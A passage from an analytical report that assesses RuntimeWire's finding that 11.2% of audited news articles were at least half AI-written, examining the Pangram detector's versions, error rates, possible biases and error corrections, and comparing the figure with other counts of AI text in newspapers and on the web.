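(6 × 150) ÷ 1,500 = 60%

RuntimeWire would flag the feature because it passes the audit's half-AI threshold. Pangram would label it "Mixed" rather than "AI", which requires more than 80%, according to Semafor in August 2026. *AI Detection*, Pangram's guide for programmers, includes a similar sample result, in which seven AI segments, two AI-assisted ones and one human one give an AI share of 70% and the label "Mixed". Pangram may therefore label some of RuntimeWire's 144 articles "Mixed", which sounds milder than the audit's headline.

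The auditor also has to decide whether to count the AI-assisted segment as AI-written. Pangram reports AI-generated and AI-assisted text as separate shares, and RuntimeWire's phrase "at least half AI-written" suggests that it used only the first. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* instead counts every segment that Pangram doesn't label human-written, which would put the feature at 70%. An article with four AI-generated segments, three AI-assisted ones and three human-written ones would fall below the one-half threshold at 40% if only AI-generated segments counted, but would pass it at 70% if AI-assisted ones counted too.

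Segments also differ in length. If the six AI segments in the feature had 100 words each and the other four had 225, the AI share would be 600 ÷ 1,500, or 40%, and RuntimeWire would not count the article. Utomo (2026), in *Pangram 4*, reports that version 4 weights its shares by the number of characters. Utomo, who works for a company that sells AI-written blog posts, also gives the company's thresholds for that version as at least 80% AI-generated for "AI" and at least 90% human for "Human", with everything else "Mixed". (Utomo then uses a text that is 85% AI-generated as an example of "Mixed", which contradicts the rule and looks like a slip.)

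Version 4 finds its segments differently. According to Utomo, it reads the text in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and estimates whether each token is human, AI-assisted or AI-generated, averaging the estimates where windows overlap. It then looks for the most probable sequence of labels across the whole document. Finally, it rounds the boundaries to whole sentences, with a minimum of about two sentences per segment. A typical news article would now cover more than one window, and a rewritten paragraph in the middle could get its own label.

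Las Vergnas found that Pangram classified identical sentences differently when the text around them changed. He also submitted one of his own articles from 2024, which openly includes passages by ChatGPT, and Pangram 4.1 rated the whole document 93% human. Some of the passages he credits to ChatGPT were in segments that Pangram classified as human with high confidence. This was one unusual document, a PDF with references and editorial material, and Las Vergnas doesn't treat it as a measure of Pangram's error rate.

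Masrour and colleagues advise users to remove headers, footers and other extra formatting before checking a text, which suggests that auditors should clean up news articles first. News pages contain a lot of this material, including photo captions, links to other stories and invitations to subscribe. Copying it all along with a short article could change the AI share that Pangram reports.

### Changes from version 2.0 to version 4

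Pangram Labs has changed its detector often, and the table lists the main releases. The entry for version 3.2 comes from *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026), and the date of version 4 comes from *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026).

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | In use in 2025 | Gives the likelihood that a text is AI-generated |
| 3.0 | December 2025 | Estimates the extent of AI involvement, with two AI-assisted labels |
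| 3.1 | 16 January 2026 | Requires more editing before it labels a text lightly AI-assisted |
| 3.2 | 27 February 2026 | Catches somewhat more AI text |
| 3.3 | 13 May 2026 | Rescales the score and catches more text from new models |
| 3.3.1 | 15 May 2026 | Divides texts of over 450 words differently |
| 3.3.2 | 18 May 2026 | Fixes a bug, changing under 3% of predictions |
| 4 | 29 July 2026 | Estimates a label for every token |

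Version 4.1 was in use by 7 November, the date on Las Vergnas's result.

The biggest change came in version 3.0, which redefined the score. In version 2.0, a score of 60% meant an estimated 60% chance that a model had written the text, and the labels included "Unlikely AI" and "Highly Likely AI". From version 3.0 on, a score of 0.6 describes how heavily a model was involved. In its guide for customers switching from version 2, Pangram warns that the two scores don't correspond one to one and tells customers to rely on the label.

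Scores from different releases of version 3 aren't safely comparable either. The "more vibrant" Kazuo Ishiguro paragraph scored 0.79 in version 3.0, which counted as moderately edited. On the scale for version 3.3, 0.79 would mean AI. But Masrour and colleagues rescaled the score for that release, so the same paragraph might now get a different number, and its old score isn't enough to tell which label it would receive.

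Version 4 uses another new formula. According to Utomo, a segment's score is the probability that it is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted. A segment that is certainly AI-assisted therefore scores 0.5, the same as one that is equally likely to be AI-generated or human-written.

Labels can change even when the scale stays the same, because the language models that Pangram has to detect keep changing. Before version 3.3, Pangram labelled some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. Pangram (2026) reports that version 3.3 improved more than fourfold on text from Claude Opus 4.7 and less often labelled the end of a long AI-written document as human. An unchanged article could therefore move from "Human" to "AI". The company also noticed slightly more false positives on human writing translated with Google Translate.

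Most clear cases probably get the same label in every version of Pangram. Russell and colleagues used version 2.0 for their study of newspapers, and the labels agreed when they rechecked their linked example articles with version 3.2. Articles near a boundary are the ones likely to change labels. Even the bug fix in version 3.3.2 could have changed the results for up to 38 articles in a sample the size of RuntimeWire's, although most of those changes might not have moved an article across the half-AI threshold.

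RuntimeWire started in May 2026, so its audit probably used Pangram version 3.3 or later. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake ...* (2026) reports that version 3 would stay available until 30 September. If RuntimeWire checked its articles in October or November, it presumably used version 4 or 4.1.

### Pangram Labs and its customers

Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded Pangram Labs in Brooklyn in 2023. Spero, the chief executive, calls himself "the internet's slop janitor" in CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that Pangram's annual revenue rose 35-fold in a year and that its monthly users grew from 2,700 in June 2025 to 120,000 in June 2026. In July the company raised $9 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures.

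Pangram's best-known partner is the newsletter platform Substack, which in the summer of 2026 arranged for readers to check posts with Pangram. Some writers objected, and one called the arrangement "guilty until proven human". Pangram also has a deal with NewsGuard, which rates news outlets.

Pangram Labs earns money when people check texts. Customers who connect their own software to version 4 pay $0.05 per 100 words, so checking 1,282 articles of 600 words each would cost about $385. An audit like RuntimeWire's is free advertising for the company. False accusations hurt its business, especially when the accused are journalists with an audience, so it has a commercial reason to keep false positives rare. In return, it accepts missing more AI text.

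Pangram Labs also contributed to some of the research that uses its detector. Spero, Emi and Katherine Thai, the company's founding research scientist, co-wrote the newspaper study by Russell and colleagues. Jenna Russell, that study's first author, also co-wrote the technical report on Pangram 4.

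## How often is Pangram wrong, and would that change the 11.2%?

Pangram very rarely flags text that people wrote without AI. The best available error rates suggest that about one of RuntimeWire's 144 flags is such a mistake. Correcting for both false flags and missed AI text would raise the 11.2% to about 11.7%. Articles that mix human and AI wording are harder to correct for, because most published error rates come from texts written entirely by people or entirely by AI.

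### The company's own error rates

Pangram Labs' most quoted figures come from one of its founders, Emi (2025), in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*. He puts the overall false positive rate at about 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) and the rate for news articles at 0.001%. The rate for recipes is much higher, at 0.23%, because they are short and often not written in full sentences.

He describes three kinds of test. The largest uses up to 10 million documents from before ChatGPT that the company kept out of training. A second uses about 1,000 documents that staff have read and judged to be human-written, and a third uses small collections of difficult cases. The hand-checked set once exposed a serious fault in an early model, which did very well on a large set of Wikipedia articles but badly on the hand-checked ones. The model had learned to recognise oddly formatted pronunciation guides in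 the large set's human articles.

A rate of 0.001% means one false flag in 100,000 news articles. Masrour and colleagues report that version 3.3 falsely flagged 0.03% of 100,199 news articles in several languages, a rate 30 times as high. The tests used different versions and probably different articles, so the higher rate doesn't show that the detector got worse. Either rate would produce less than one false flag, on average, in a sample of 1,282 articles.

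Glickenhaus and colleagues report that version 4 of Pangram has a false positive rate of 0.0041% and a miss rate of 0.34%. According to *Pangram 4 review*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI that quotes Pangram's documentation, the false positive rate comes from a million samples of English web text, which means 41 were wrongly flagged. The Decoder reports that version 4 produces 14 times fewer false positives than its predecessor. If that comparison used the same test, the predecessor's rate was about 0.06%, several times the 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) that Emi gave in 2025.

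The company is less confident about catching AI text. In The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem*, chief executive Max Spero cites a test in which Pangram missed about one AI text in 70. Masrour and colleagues report a similar miss rate, 1.5%, for a random sample of chatbot answers.

### What outside tests found

University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas report the most detailed outside test of Pangram on news in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including 300 news articles, and had four language models write a matching passage for each. They ran all the passages through Pangram, two commercial rivals and an older open-source detector.

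At thresholds of 0.5 or above, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages. At 0.5, it missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them.

Russell and colleagues cite a false positive rate of 0.08% from the same paper, but it comes from a separate calculation. Jabarian and Imas also looked for the threshold that best separated human and AI texts in each genre. For news it was about 0.24, and 0.08% is the error rate at that looser setting. Since 0.08% of 300 articles is less than one article, the figure is presumably an average over the four models, with one false flag in 1,200 comparisons. Choosing a threshold on the same texts used to measure the errors also tends to make a detector look more accurate than it is. The 0.08% is therefore rough, but it is reasonable to use for RuntimeWire because it is higher than Pangram's own rates for news.

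The models in that study are now old. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested Pangram 3.3.2 on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on 495 human passages from before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram flagged none of the human passages and caught all 297 AI passages that came from a simple prompt. It did worse when the models imitated an author's style after reading five of their passages, missing 1% of the fiction, 4% of the blog posts and 25% of the scientific writing. The test included no news articles.

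In three smaller tests, Pangram made no errors on human text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested it on 200 human-written texts, some of them news articles, and 200 new AI texts, and it classified all 400 correctly. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Reagle ran 278 of his students' responses from before ChatGPT through Pangram, which rated them all human. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues are critics of detectors, but their paper *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports no false positives among 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

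The largest outside test covers ordinary web pages, which are closer to what a news audit collects. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages drawn at random from web archives made between 2019 and 2021. It flagged two, even counting "mixed" verdicts.

A detector can make no errors in a test and still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false flags in n texts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when p is 3 ÷ n. The last column of the table gives the highest false positive rate that still fits each result reasonably well, calculated with this rule or its equivalent for two errors. The calculation treats the texts as independent, although some share an author.

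| Test | Human-written texts | Flagged | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Reagle | 278 | 0 | 1.1% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |

None of these tests is large enough to confirm the company's 0.001% false-positive rate for news. That would take about 300,000 human-written articles with no false flags. But RuntimeWire's count doesn't depend on that much precision, because at any rate below 0.1%, the audit would contain about one false flag at most.

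The researchers used old texts in all these tests to be sure that people wrote them, so they could not measure how often Pangram wrongly flags current human writing. Some writers may have picked up habits from chatbots. Alex Kirshner, a Slate writer quoted in The Week's *Pangram* (2026), worries that he has, and he rewrites his own sentences to satisfy the detector. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, with rates ranging from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. AI editing probably explains most of the rise from zero, but the researchers didn't know which authors had used AI, so false flags on newer human writing could account for some of it.

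Web pages can also cause errors that clean test passages don't. Visokay and colleagues mainly used a free, weaker detector that Pangram Labs released. They set its threshold to flag 1% of human text in standard test collections, but it flagged 4.5% of old pages that were entirely in English and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused them. Pangram 4 avoided almost all of these errors, so the problem seems much smaller in the commercial product.

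Detection rates vary more than false positive rates do. Visokay and colleagues also tried Pangram 4 on RAID, a public test collection with many texts from 2023 models. Pangram 4 missed 4% of the AI texts that the free detector had caught and 36% of those the free detector had missed. The free detector caught 72%, so Pangram 4 must have missed about 13% overall (0.72 × 4% + 0.28 × 36%). Masrour and colleagues report that version 3.3 missed only 0.93% of a random sample from RAID, though the two teams may have used different parts of the collection. When Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tried to mislead Pangram, the detector labelled AI text as human 86% of the time in a set of 588 samples.

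### Is Pangram biased against some writers?

A low average error rate could hide a high one for a particular group. In 2023, Stanford researchers led by Weixin Liang tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of them, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Pangram was not among the seven detectors, several of which relied on perplexity.

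Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the same 91 essays. This is weak evidence because the essays have been public for years and a company could train on them. For this reason, they warn readers in their own documentation not to trust public tests as a current measure.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran a more realistic check in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, using 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. Half of the admissions cycles they studied came before ChatGPT's release, and their main detector, GPTZero, flagged almost nothing from those three cycles. They found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others. This shows that a modern detector can avoid the bias that Liang's team found, though it isn't direct evidence about Pangram.

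The dispute over Pangram has centred on African writers. In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize, a major award for African short stories. The Week reports that Pangram flagged almost the entire story as AI-generated, and that Kundizeza says it is entirely his own work. Timi Olagunju argues against such accusations in general in The Pan African Review. He says AI learned its fluency from human writers, so a careful writer who sounds like a chatbot should get "the presumption of humanity". On this view, detectors penalise people who were taught formal, correct English at school.

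If that were the cause, Pangram should also flag African writers' work from before chatbots were widely used. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, reports that the blogger Cremieux tested this on 150 Pan African Review articles from before 2024, and Pangram flagged none. The flagged share rose in 2024 and much more steeply in 2025 and 2026. Schooling doesn't change that quickly, so growing AI use is the likelier explanation. Pangram also flagged Olagunju's article as 100% AI-generated.

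Pangram could have passed this test because its training data included the old articles, labelled as human. Cremieux asked Spero about this, and Spero said the company had not trained on the magazine. Even so, a clean result on 150 articles is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 2%, far above the rates in the table's larger tests. The test also covered only one magazine's essays, so it cannot show who wrote a particular short story.

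Moderate bias would make little difference to RuntimeWire's total, though it would matter a great deal to the writers wrongly flagged. If second-language writers had written 200 of the 1,282 articles without AI, a 2% false positive rate would add four flags, or 0.3 percentage points.

### Checking Pangram against GPTZero

Russell and colleagues compared the two detectors on news. They took 1,000 newspaper articles, 500 that Pangram had called human-written and 500 that it had called AI-generated, and ran them through GPTZero. The detectors agreed on 88.2% overall. GPTZero agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's human verdicts and 78.4% of its AI verdicts. (Those two figures average 88.4%, so one of the three is slightly off.)

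GPTZero therefore disputed about 108 of the 500 AI verdicts. The researchers think the main reason is that the detectors treat mixed text differently. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, so the disagreements don't show which detector was wrong. Agreement doesn't prove a verdict right either, since two detectors can make the same mistake.

If GPTZero were always right, applying the rates from this comparison to RuntimeWire's sample would confirm about 113 of the 144 flags and add about 18 unflagged articles. Many individual verdicts would change, but the total would be about 131 articles, or 10.2%, only one percentage point lower. This estimate is rough because Russell and colleagues used an older version of Pangram and left out articles it had labelled mixed, while RuntimeWire's sample probably includes some.

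### Correcting the count for errors

An audit's flagged share contains the AI-written articles that the detector caught and the human-written ones that it wrongly flagged. If t is the true share of AI-written articles, d the detection rate and p the false positive rate, then

flagged share = t × d + (1 − t) × p

Solving for t gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − p) ÷ (d − p)

With a false positive rate of 0.08% and a detection rate of 95%, the true share is (0.1123 − 0.0008) ÷ (0.95 − 0.0008), or 11.7%. The table compares this with two more pessimistic cases.

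| False positive rate | Detection rate | Corrected share | Wrong flags among the 144 | AI-written articles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 95% | 11.7% | About 1 | About 8 |
| 1% | 80% | 13.0% | About 11 | About 33 |
| 5% | 95% | 6.9% | About 60 | About 4 |

The evidence supports the first case best. The third would substantially change the finding, since four in ten flags would be wrong, but it doesn't fit the tests. At a 5% false positive rate, Jabarian and Imas should have seen about 15 false flags among their 300 news articles. They found none, which would have had about a one in five million chance of happening. Visokay and colleagues should have seen about 1,000 flags on their old web pages, but they saw two.

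The second case's false positive rate of 1% is probably too high, since it would have produced about 200 flags on those web pages. But its detection rate of 80% is possible, because Pangram could well miss a fifth of the AI text in some samples, especially if many writers ask a model to imitate their style. With a false positive rate of 0.08% and a detection rate of 80%, the true share would be 14.0%.

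The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 11.2%, depending on which kind of error is more common. With a detection rate of 95%, wrong flags outnumber missed articles only if the false positive rate is above about 0.6%. Nearly all the evidence puts it well below that, so the true share is more likely to be above 11.2% than below it, considering only errors on wholly human and wholly AI articles. These corrections apply only to the articles RuntimeWire checked and don't account for sampling error from the choice of articles.

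RuntimeWire could measure the false positive rate itself by running 1,282 articles that the same outlets published before 2022 through the same version of Pangram and counting every flag as an error. This would cost a few hundred dollars. Visokay and colleagues took this approach with old pages from the same web archives as their recent ones. Testing the outlets' own articles would also reveal errors caused by their page templates or house style, which no general test can do.

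### Articles near the half-AI threshold

The correction sorts articles into two groups, and RuntimeWire's rule divides them at 50% AI-written. An article that is 40% AI-written therefore counts as human-written, but the 0.08% false positive rate doesn't apply to it, because that rate comes from texts with no AI wording. Pangram would flag the article if it overestimated the AI share by just ten percentage points. Similarly, a detection rate measured on wholly AI-written texts is too high for an article that is 60% AI-written.

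Such articles may be common. Russell and colleagues report that Pangram labelled 3.98% of recent newspaper articles mixed and 5.24% AI-generated. At the same rate, RuntimeWire's sample would contain 51 mixed articles. Suppose 30 of them were less than half AI-written, 21 were more than half, and Pangram misclassified a third of each group. It would wrongly flag ten articles and miss seven, for a net error of three, or 0.2 percentage points. If Pangram instead got all 51 wrong in the same direction, the error would be 4 percentage points. That is an extreme case, but the error could be even larger if the sample had more mixed articles.

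There is some evidence that Pangram is less accurate on text that mixes human and AI writing. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, reports that he could change its verdict on a passage by changing the text around it. Pangram labelled human passages as AI when they were surrounded by AI text, and vice versa. Las Vergnas saw the same effect on a smaller scale. This kind of error pushes a mixed article's estimated AI share towards 0% or 100%, so it could move an article across the threshold in either direction.

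In a paper by Masrour and colleagues, who include Spero, the company acknowledges that version 3.2 sometimes mistook the end of a long AI-written article for human writing. Such an article could be scored as less than half AI-written and drop out of an audit's count. Glickenhaus and colleagues say that version 4 is better at finding where human text ends and AI text begins. Their figures for version 4, 0.0041% and 0.34%, don't measure how often it misjudges whether a mixed article is more than half AI-written.

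AI-edited text also complicates the error rate, because people disagree about whether flagging it is a mistake. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of the 306 older abstracts. Pangram had flagged none of the originals, but it flagged 64.4% of the edited versions. When the model instead wrote a new abstract from each full article, Pangram flagged 97.4%.

The 64.4% is a very high false positive rate if the reworked abstracts count as human work. Karr and colleagues lean toward that view because many universities allow this kind of help. Someone who classifies text by who worded it would instead say that Pangram missed the other 35.6%. The instruction asked for more than corrected grammar, so the model probably wrote many of the sentences.

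The same question arises when a reporter asks a chatbot to improve a finished story. Some of the 144 flagged articles may be stories like this, and none of the corrections above would remove them.

A direct test would run Pangram on articles whose AI share is already known and count how often it wrongly places them above or below 50%. The collection from Dycke and colleagues is suitable because it records how much of each text came from a model. Visokay and colleagues used 258 of its co-written texts to compare detectors, and the free version of Pangram flagged 94.2% of them. But that task was easier, since Pangram only had to detect that a model had been involved, and in the median text the model had produced 77% of the words. RuntimeWire's rule requires an accurate estimate of the share itself, particularly between about 30% and 70%.

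## How does 11.2% compare with other counts?

In the closest comparison, Russell and colleagues found AI text in 9.1% of American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. RuntimeWire's figure is higher, although its rule for counting an article is stricter. But the two audits checked different articles, so the gap isn't evidence that AI writing grew between them. Other counts range from 3% of guest columns in three national papers to about half of new articles on the web, mainly because they cover different kinds of text.

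### American newspapers in the summer of 2025

Russell and colleagues, a team led from the University of Maryland, started with a directory of 6,175 American newspaper websites. They kept the 1,528 that were reachable and had an active RSS feed, a list of new articles that software can read. About twice a week from 15 June to 15 September, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each paper. For a few papers, including the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, they used a commercial archive instead.

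Pangram 2.0 labelled 5.2% of the 186,507 articles AI-generated and another 3.9% mixed, for a total of 17,059 articles with some AI text. False positives probably explain little of this, since the same version flagged only five (0.1%) of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022.

The sample leans towards local papers and leaves out print-only papers and most sites without a feed. It also contains 16,580 articles that closely match another article in the sample, many of them from the Associated Press. Pangram labelled 6.7% of these AI-generated. Removing them all would lower the AI-generated share by only about a tenth of a point.

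Russell and colleagues presented the study at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. The study includes hand checks of disclosure and accuracy, and a comparison with GPTZero.

The table shows where Pangram found the most and the least AI text. The percentages for Boone and Advance come from the University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, and the rest come from the paper.

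| Breakdown | High shares | Low shares |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation | Below 100,000: 9.3% | Above 100,000: 1.7% |
| Topic | Weather 27.7%, science and technology 16.1%, health 11.7% | Conflict and war 4.3%, crime and law 5.2%, religion 5.3% |
| Owner | Boone Newsmedia 20.9%, Advance Publications 13.4% | Hearst and Nash Holdings, each under 1% |
| Language | Other than English: 31.0% | English: 8.0% |
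| State | Maryland 16.5%, Alabama 13.9%, Tennessee 13.6% | New Hampshire 2.9%, Massachusetts 3.4% |

The circulation figures mostly date from 2019 and cover only about half of the newspapers. Among papers with a circulation below 100,000, the share of articles with AI text ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 8.5% and a median of 2.9%. A minority of small papers therefore accounts for much of the AI text. The median for large papers was 1.8%, not far below the median for small ones.

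Some of this concentration reflects ownership. Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com, had AI text in 81% of its weather articles. At Boone Newsmedia, AI text was spread across more subjects and appeared in 67.7% of science and technology articles and 55.7% of lifestyle articles. At CherryRoad Media, it was common in sports articles (37.8%). The university calls Advance the heaviest user after Boone, but the paper reports an overall rate above 15% for CherryRoad, which would place it ahead of Advance.

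The differences between topics could come from the detector, if it made more mistakes on some subjects than on others. To check, the team compared opinion pieces from 2022 and 2025. Pangram flagged 5 of 4,344 in 2022, with no clear difference between topics, and 267 of 7,932 in 2025, with clear differences. A difference in 2022 would have been hard to detect with only five flags, but the low total means that no common topic was producing many false flags.

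Articles in languages other than English made up about 5% of the sample but about a sixth of the articles with AI text. Most were in Spanish. To test whether machine translation could be causing the flags, the team had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Pangram's verdict stayed the same after translation 83.2% of the time, and when it changed, it usually went from AI to human. In Spanish, 32 articles lost their AI verdict and 4 gained one. Machine translation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 31.0%, although the researchers tested only one translation model.

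Russell and colleagues warn readers not to treat any of these results as rankings, judgments of quality or accusations of wrongdoing, although the university's news item ranks the owners. The researchers draw no conclusions about the intent or conduct of individual journalists, outlets or companies. False positives, at a rate of about 0.1%, cannot explain the 20.9% found across Boone's newspapers, so those papers very probably did publish a lot of AI text. Readers cannot tell from the rate who supplied the text or whether an editor had approved its use.

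### Opinion pages at three national papers

Russell and colleagues also checked 44,803 opinion pieces that the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post published between August 2022 and September 2025. The share with AI text rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. This is good evidence of growth, because the newspapers, the detector version and the threshold stayed the same.

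In the summer of 2025, 4.56% of opinion pieces were flagged, against 0.71% of news articles in the same papers. The gap was widest at the Washington Post (5.51% against 0.55%) and narrowest at the New York Times (2.94% against 1.80%). Rates were highest for politicians, executives and scientists writing as guests, and below 0.5% for veteran columnists. Most of the flagged pieces were labeled mixed, so only about 0.6% of all the opinion pieces were labeled AI-generated.

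A year later, Semafor checked 310 guest columns published in the same three papers over about a month, up to late August 2026. It flagged 10 (3.2%) at its 80% threshold and found some AI text in 50. The New York Times ran 12 of those 50 columns and the Washington Post ran 17, which leaves 21 for the Wall Street Journal. The reporter, Reed Albergotti, was surprised that there were so few.

The difference between 4.56% and 16.1% in the share of pieces with any AI text may not reflect growth, because the two counts cover different writers. Semafor counted only guest columns, while the earlier figure includes staff columnists, whose pieces almost never contained AI text. If guests had written 28% of the opinion pieces in 2025 and all the AI text was theirs, about 16% of guest pieces would already have contained some that summer, with no growth since.

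The share of pieces that are entirely or almost entirely AI-written is harder to explain this way. It rose from about 0.6% to 3.2%, and the guests' rate would have stayed the same only if they wrote just 19% of the pieces in 2025. Some real growth therefore seems likely, but Pangram had also changed by then, and Semafor's 80% rule doesn't exactly match the older label.

### Articles and pages across the web

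Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports by far the highest share for articles. In the first three months of 2026, 49.9% of new English-language articles on the web were primarily AI-generated, almost the same as a year earlier (49.6%). Graphite averaged the shares from its three detectors.

The figure describes what gets published, which may be very different from what people read. In a separate study, Graphite found that most articles generated primarily by AI don't appear in Google or ChatGPT results, and it suspects they get less traffic than human-written ones.

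Pangram did worse in Graphite's error check than in other researchers' tests on old texts. It labelled 1.84% of 15,700 articles dated between January 2020 and November 2022 as primarily AI-generated, or about 290. When Visokay and colleagues tested it on 20,100 old web pages, it flagged only two. This may be because they used copies archived between 2019 and 2021, which nobody could have changed afterwards. Graphite relied on the publication date on the page, and a website can rewrite an old article with AI and keep its date. Copyleaks and GPTZero flagged similar shares of Graphite's articles (1.84% and 1.36%), which would make sense if some of them contained AI text.

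If Pangram's false positive rate were actually 1.84%, which is a pessimistic assumption, about 21 of RuntimeWire's 144 flags would be wrong. If Pangram also caught 95% of largely AI-written articles, the corrected share would be 10.1%, compared with the reported 11.2%.

Counts of whole web pages, including old ones, give lower results. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English-language pages archived in July 2026. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. The detector and threshold were the same for both figures, so the difference comes entirely from excluding older and undated pages. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew's account of its methods, so the 35% is based on a small and perhaps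 unusual group.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That is more than twice Pew's 10%, although both teams used the same web archive, a month apart, and the same free version of Pangram. Their methods differed. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text, included all languages, added a second detector for English pages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. Pew reported the share of pages its detector flagged, without correcting for mistakes.

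The share of pages with AI text also varies with how well linked a site is. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Financial Times, and on 27.5% in the least central, which consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. An audit of well-known publications would therefore probably find less AI text than an audit of obscure ones. This resembles the pattern among newspapers, where large papers have less AI text than the minority of small ones that use it heavily.

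### Counts from outside the United States

No public count of news articles outside the United States in 2026 appears to give a percentage comparable with RuntimeWire's. The largest worldwide count, NewsCatcher's *60 000 ai generated news articles are published every day*, covers 857,434 articles that 26,675 publishers released on 1 July 2024. Pangram Labs checked the articles, and the 60,000 in the title is about 7% of them. NewsCatcher sells news data and Pangram Labs sells detection, so both companies stood to gain from a striking number.

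The 2026 figures that extend beyond the United States don't cover news in general. The 24% estimate by Visokay and colleagues covers pages in every language. They found AI text more often on English pages than on others, whereas in American newspapers it is more common in other languages. Those non-English newspapers are often small local outlets, and some may use AI to translate. The test of the Pan African Review that Whitcomb describes found a steep rise in flags in 2025 and 2026, but it covers only one magazine.

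*Detection of Large Language Model Usage in Austrian News Media* tries to detect AI writing without a commercial detector by looking for dashes, which chatbots use heavily in both English and German. It includes an example of a German article written by ChatGPT that contains 13 dashes.

Counting em dashes is a poor substitute for using a detector, as Pew's data show. On web pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes fell from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 4.6 in late 2024. Over the same period, the share of .com pages on which Bestvater and colleagues' detector found signs of AI authorship rose from 1.6% to 4.7%. Someone counting dashes would have concluded that AI writing was becoming rarer. The dash rate then more than doubled by early 2026, so it depends on the habits of particular models as well as on how much people use them.

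### The counts side by side

The table lists the main counts. "Any AI text" means that an article counts even if only part of it appears to be AI-written.

| Publisher | Period | Kind of text | Threshold | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuntimeWire | Not public; published November 2026 | News articles from undisclosed outlets | At least half AI-written | Pangram, version not public | 11.2% |
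| Russell and colleagues | June–September 2025 | US newspaper articles | Any AI text | Pangram 2.0 | 9.1% |
| Russell and colleagues | June–September 2025 | US newspaper articles | AI-generated label only | Pangram 2.0 | 5.2% |
| Russell and colleagues | June–September 2025 | Opinion pieces in three national papers | Any AI text | Pangram 2.0 | 4.56% |
| Semafor | About a month to late August 2026 | Guest columns in the same three papers | At least 80% AI | Pangram, version not stated | 3.2% |
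| Semafor | About a month to late August 2026 | Guest columns in the same three papers | Any AI text | Pangram, version not stated | 16.1% |
| Graphite | January–March 2026 | New English web articles and listicles | Mostly AI; assisted text included with Pangram | Pangram (April 2026), Copyleaks, GPTZero | 49.9% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | July 2026 | English web pages of any age | Score of at least 0.2 out of 1 | Open Pangram | 10% |
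| Visokay and colleagues | August 2026 | Web pages of any age, all languages | Any AI text, corrected for errors | Open Pangram and Binoculars | About 24% |
| Aerts | June 2026 | Press releases on PR Newswire | Any AI text | Pangram, version not stated | 48% |
| NewsCatcher | 1 July 2024 | News articles worldwide | Not stated | Pangram, version not stated | About 7% |

Most of these counts depend on Pangram or its free version, so they don't independently confirm one another. If Pangram consistently misclassified some kind of article, the error would affect many rows of the table. Graphite's count is the only one that averages results from competing commercial detectors. The company's previous study used a single detector and put the share of AI-generated articles 3.3 percentage points higher on average.

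### How much the threshold matters

RuntimeWire's half-AI threshold would probably include the 5.2% of articles labelled AI-generated in the newspapers that Russell and colleagues checked, plus some of the 3.9% labelled mixed, for a total between 5.2% and 9.1%. Under that rule, RuntimeWire's 11.2% is between 2.1 and 6.0 percentage points higher. Comparing 11.2% directly with 9.1% gives the smallest possible gap, because the 9.1% includes all the mixed articles.

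This conversion is approximate because Pangram Labs redefined the score after version 2.0. An article with a few heavily edited paragraphs might get a different label today.

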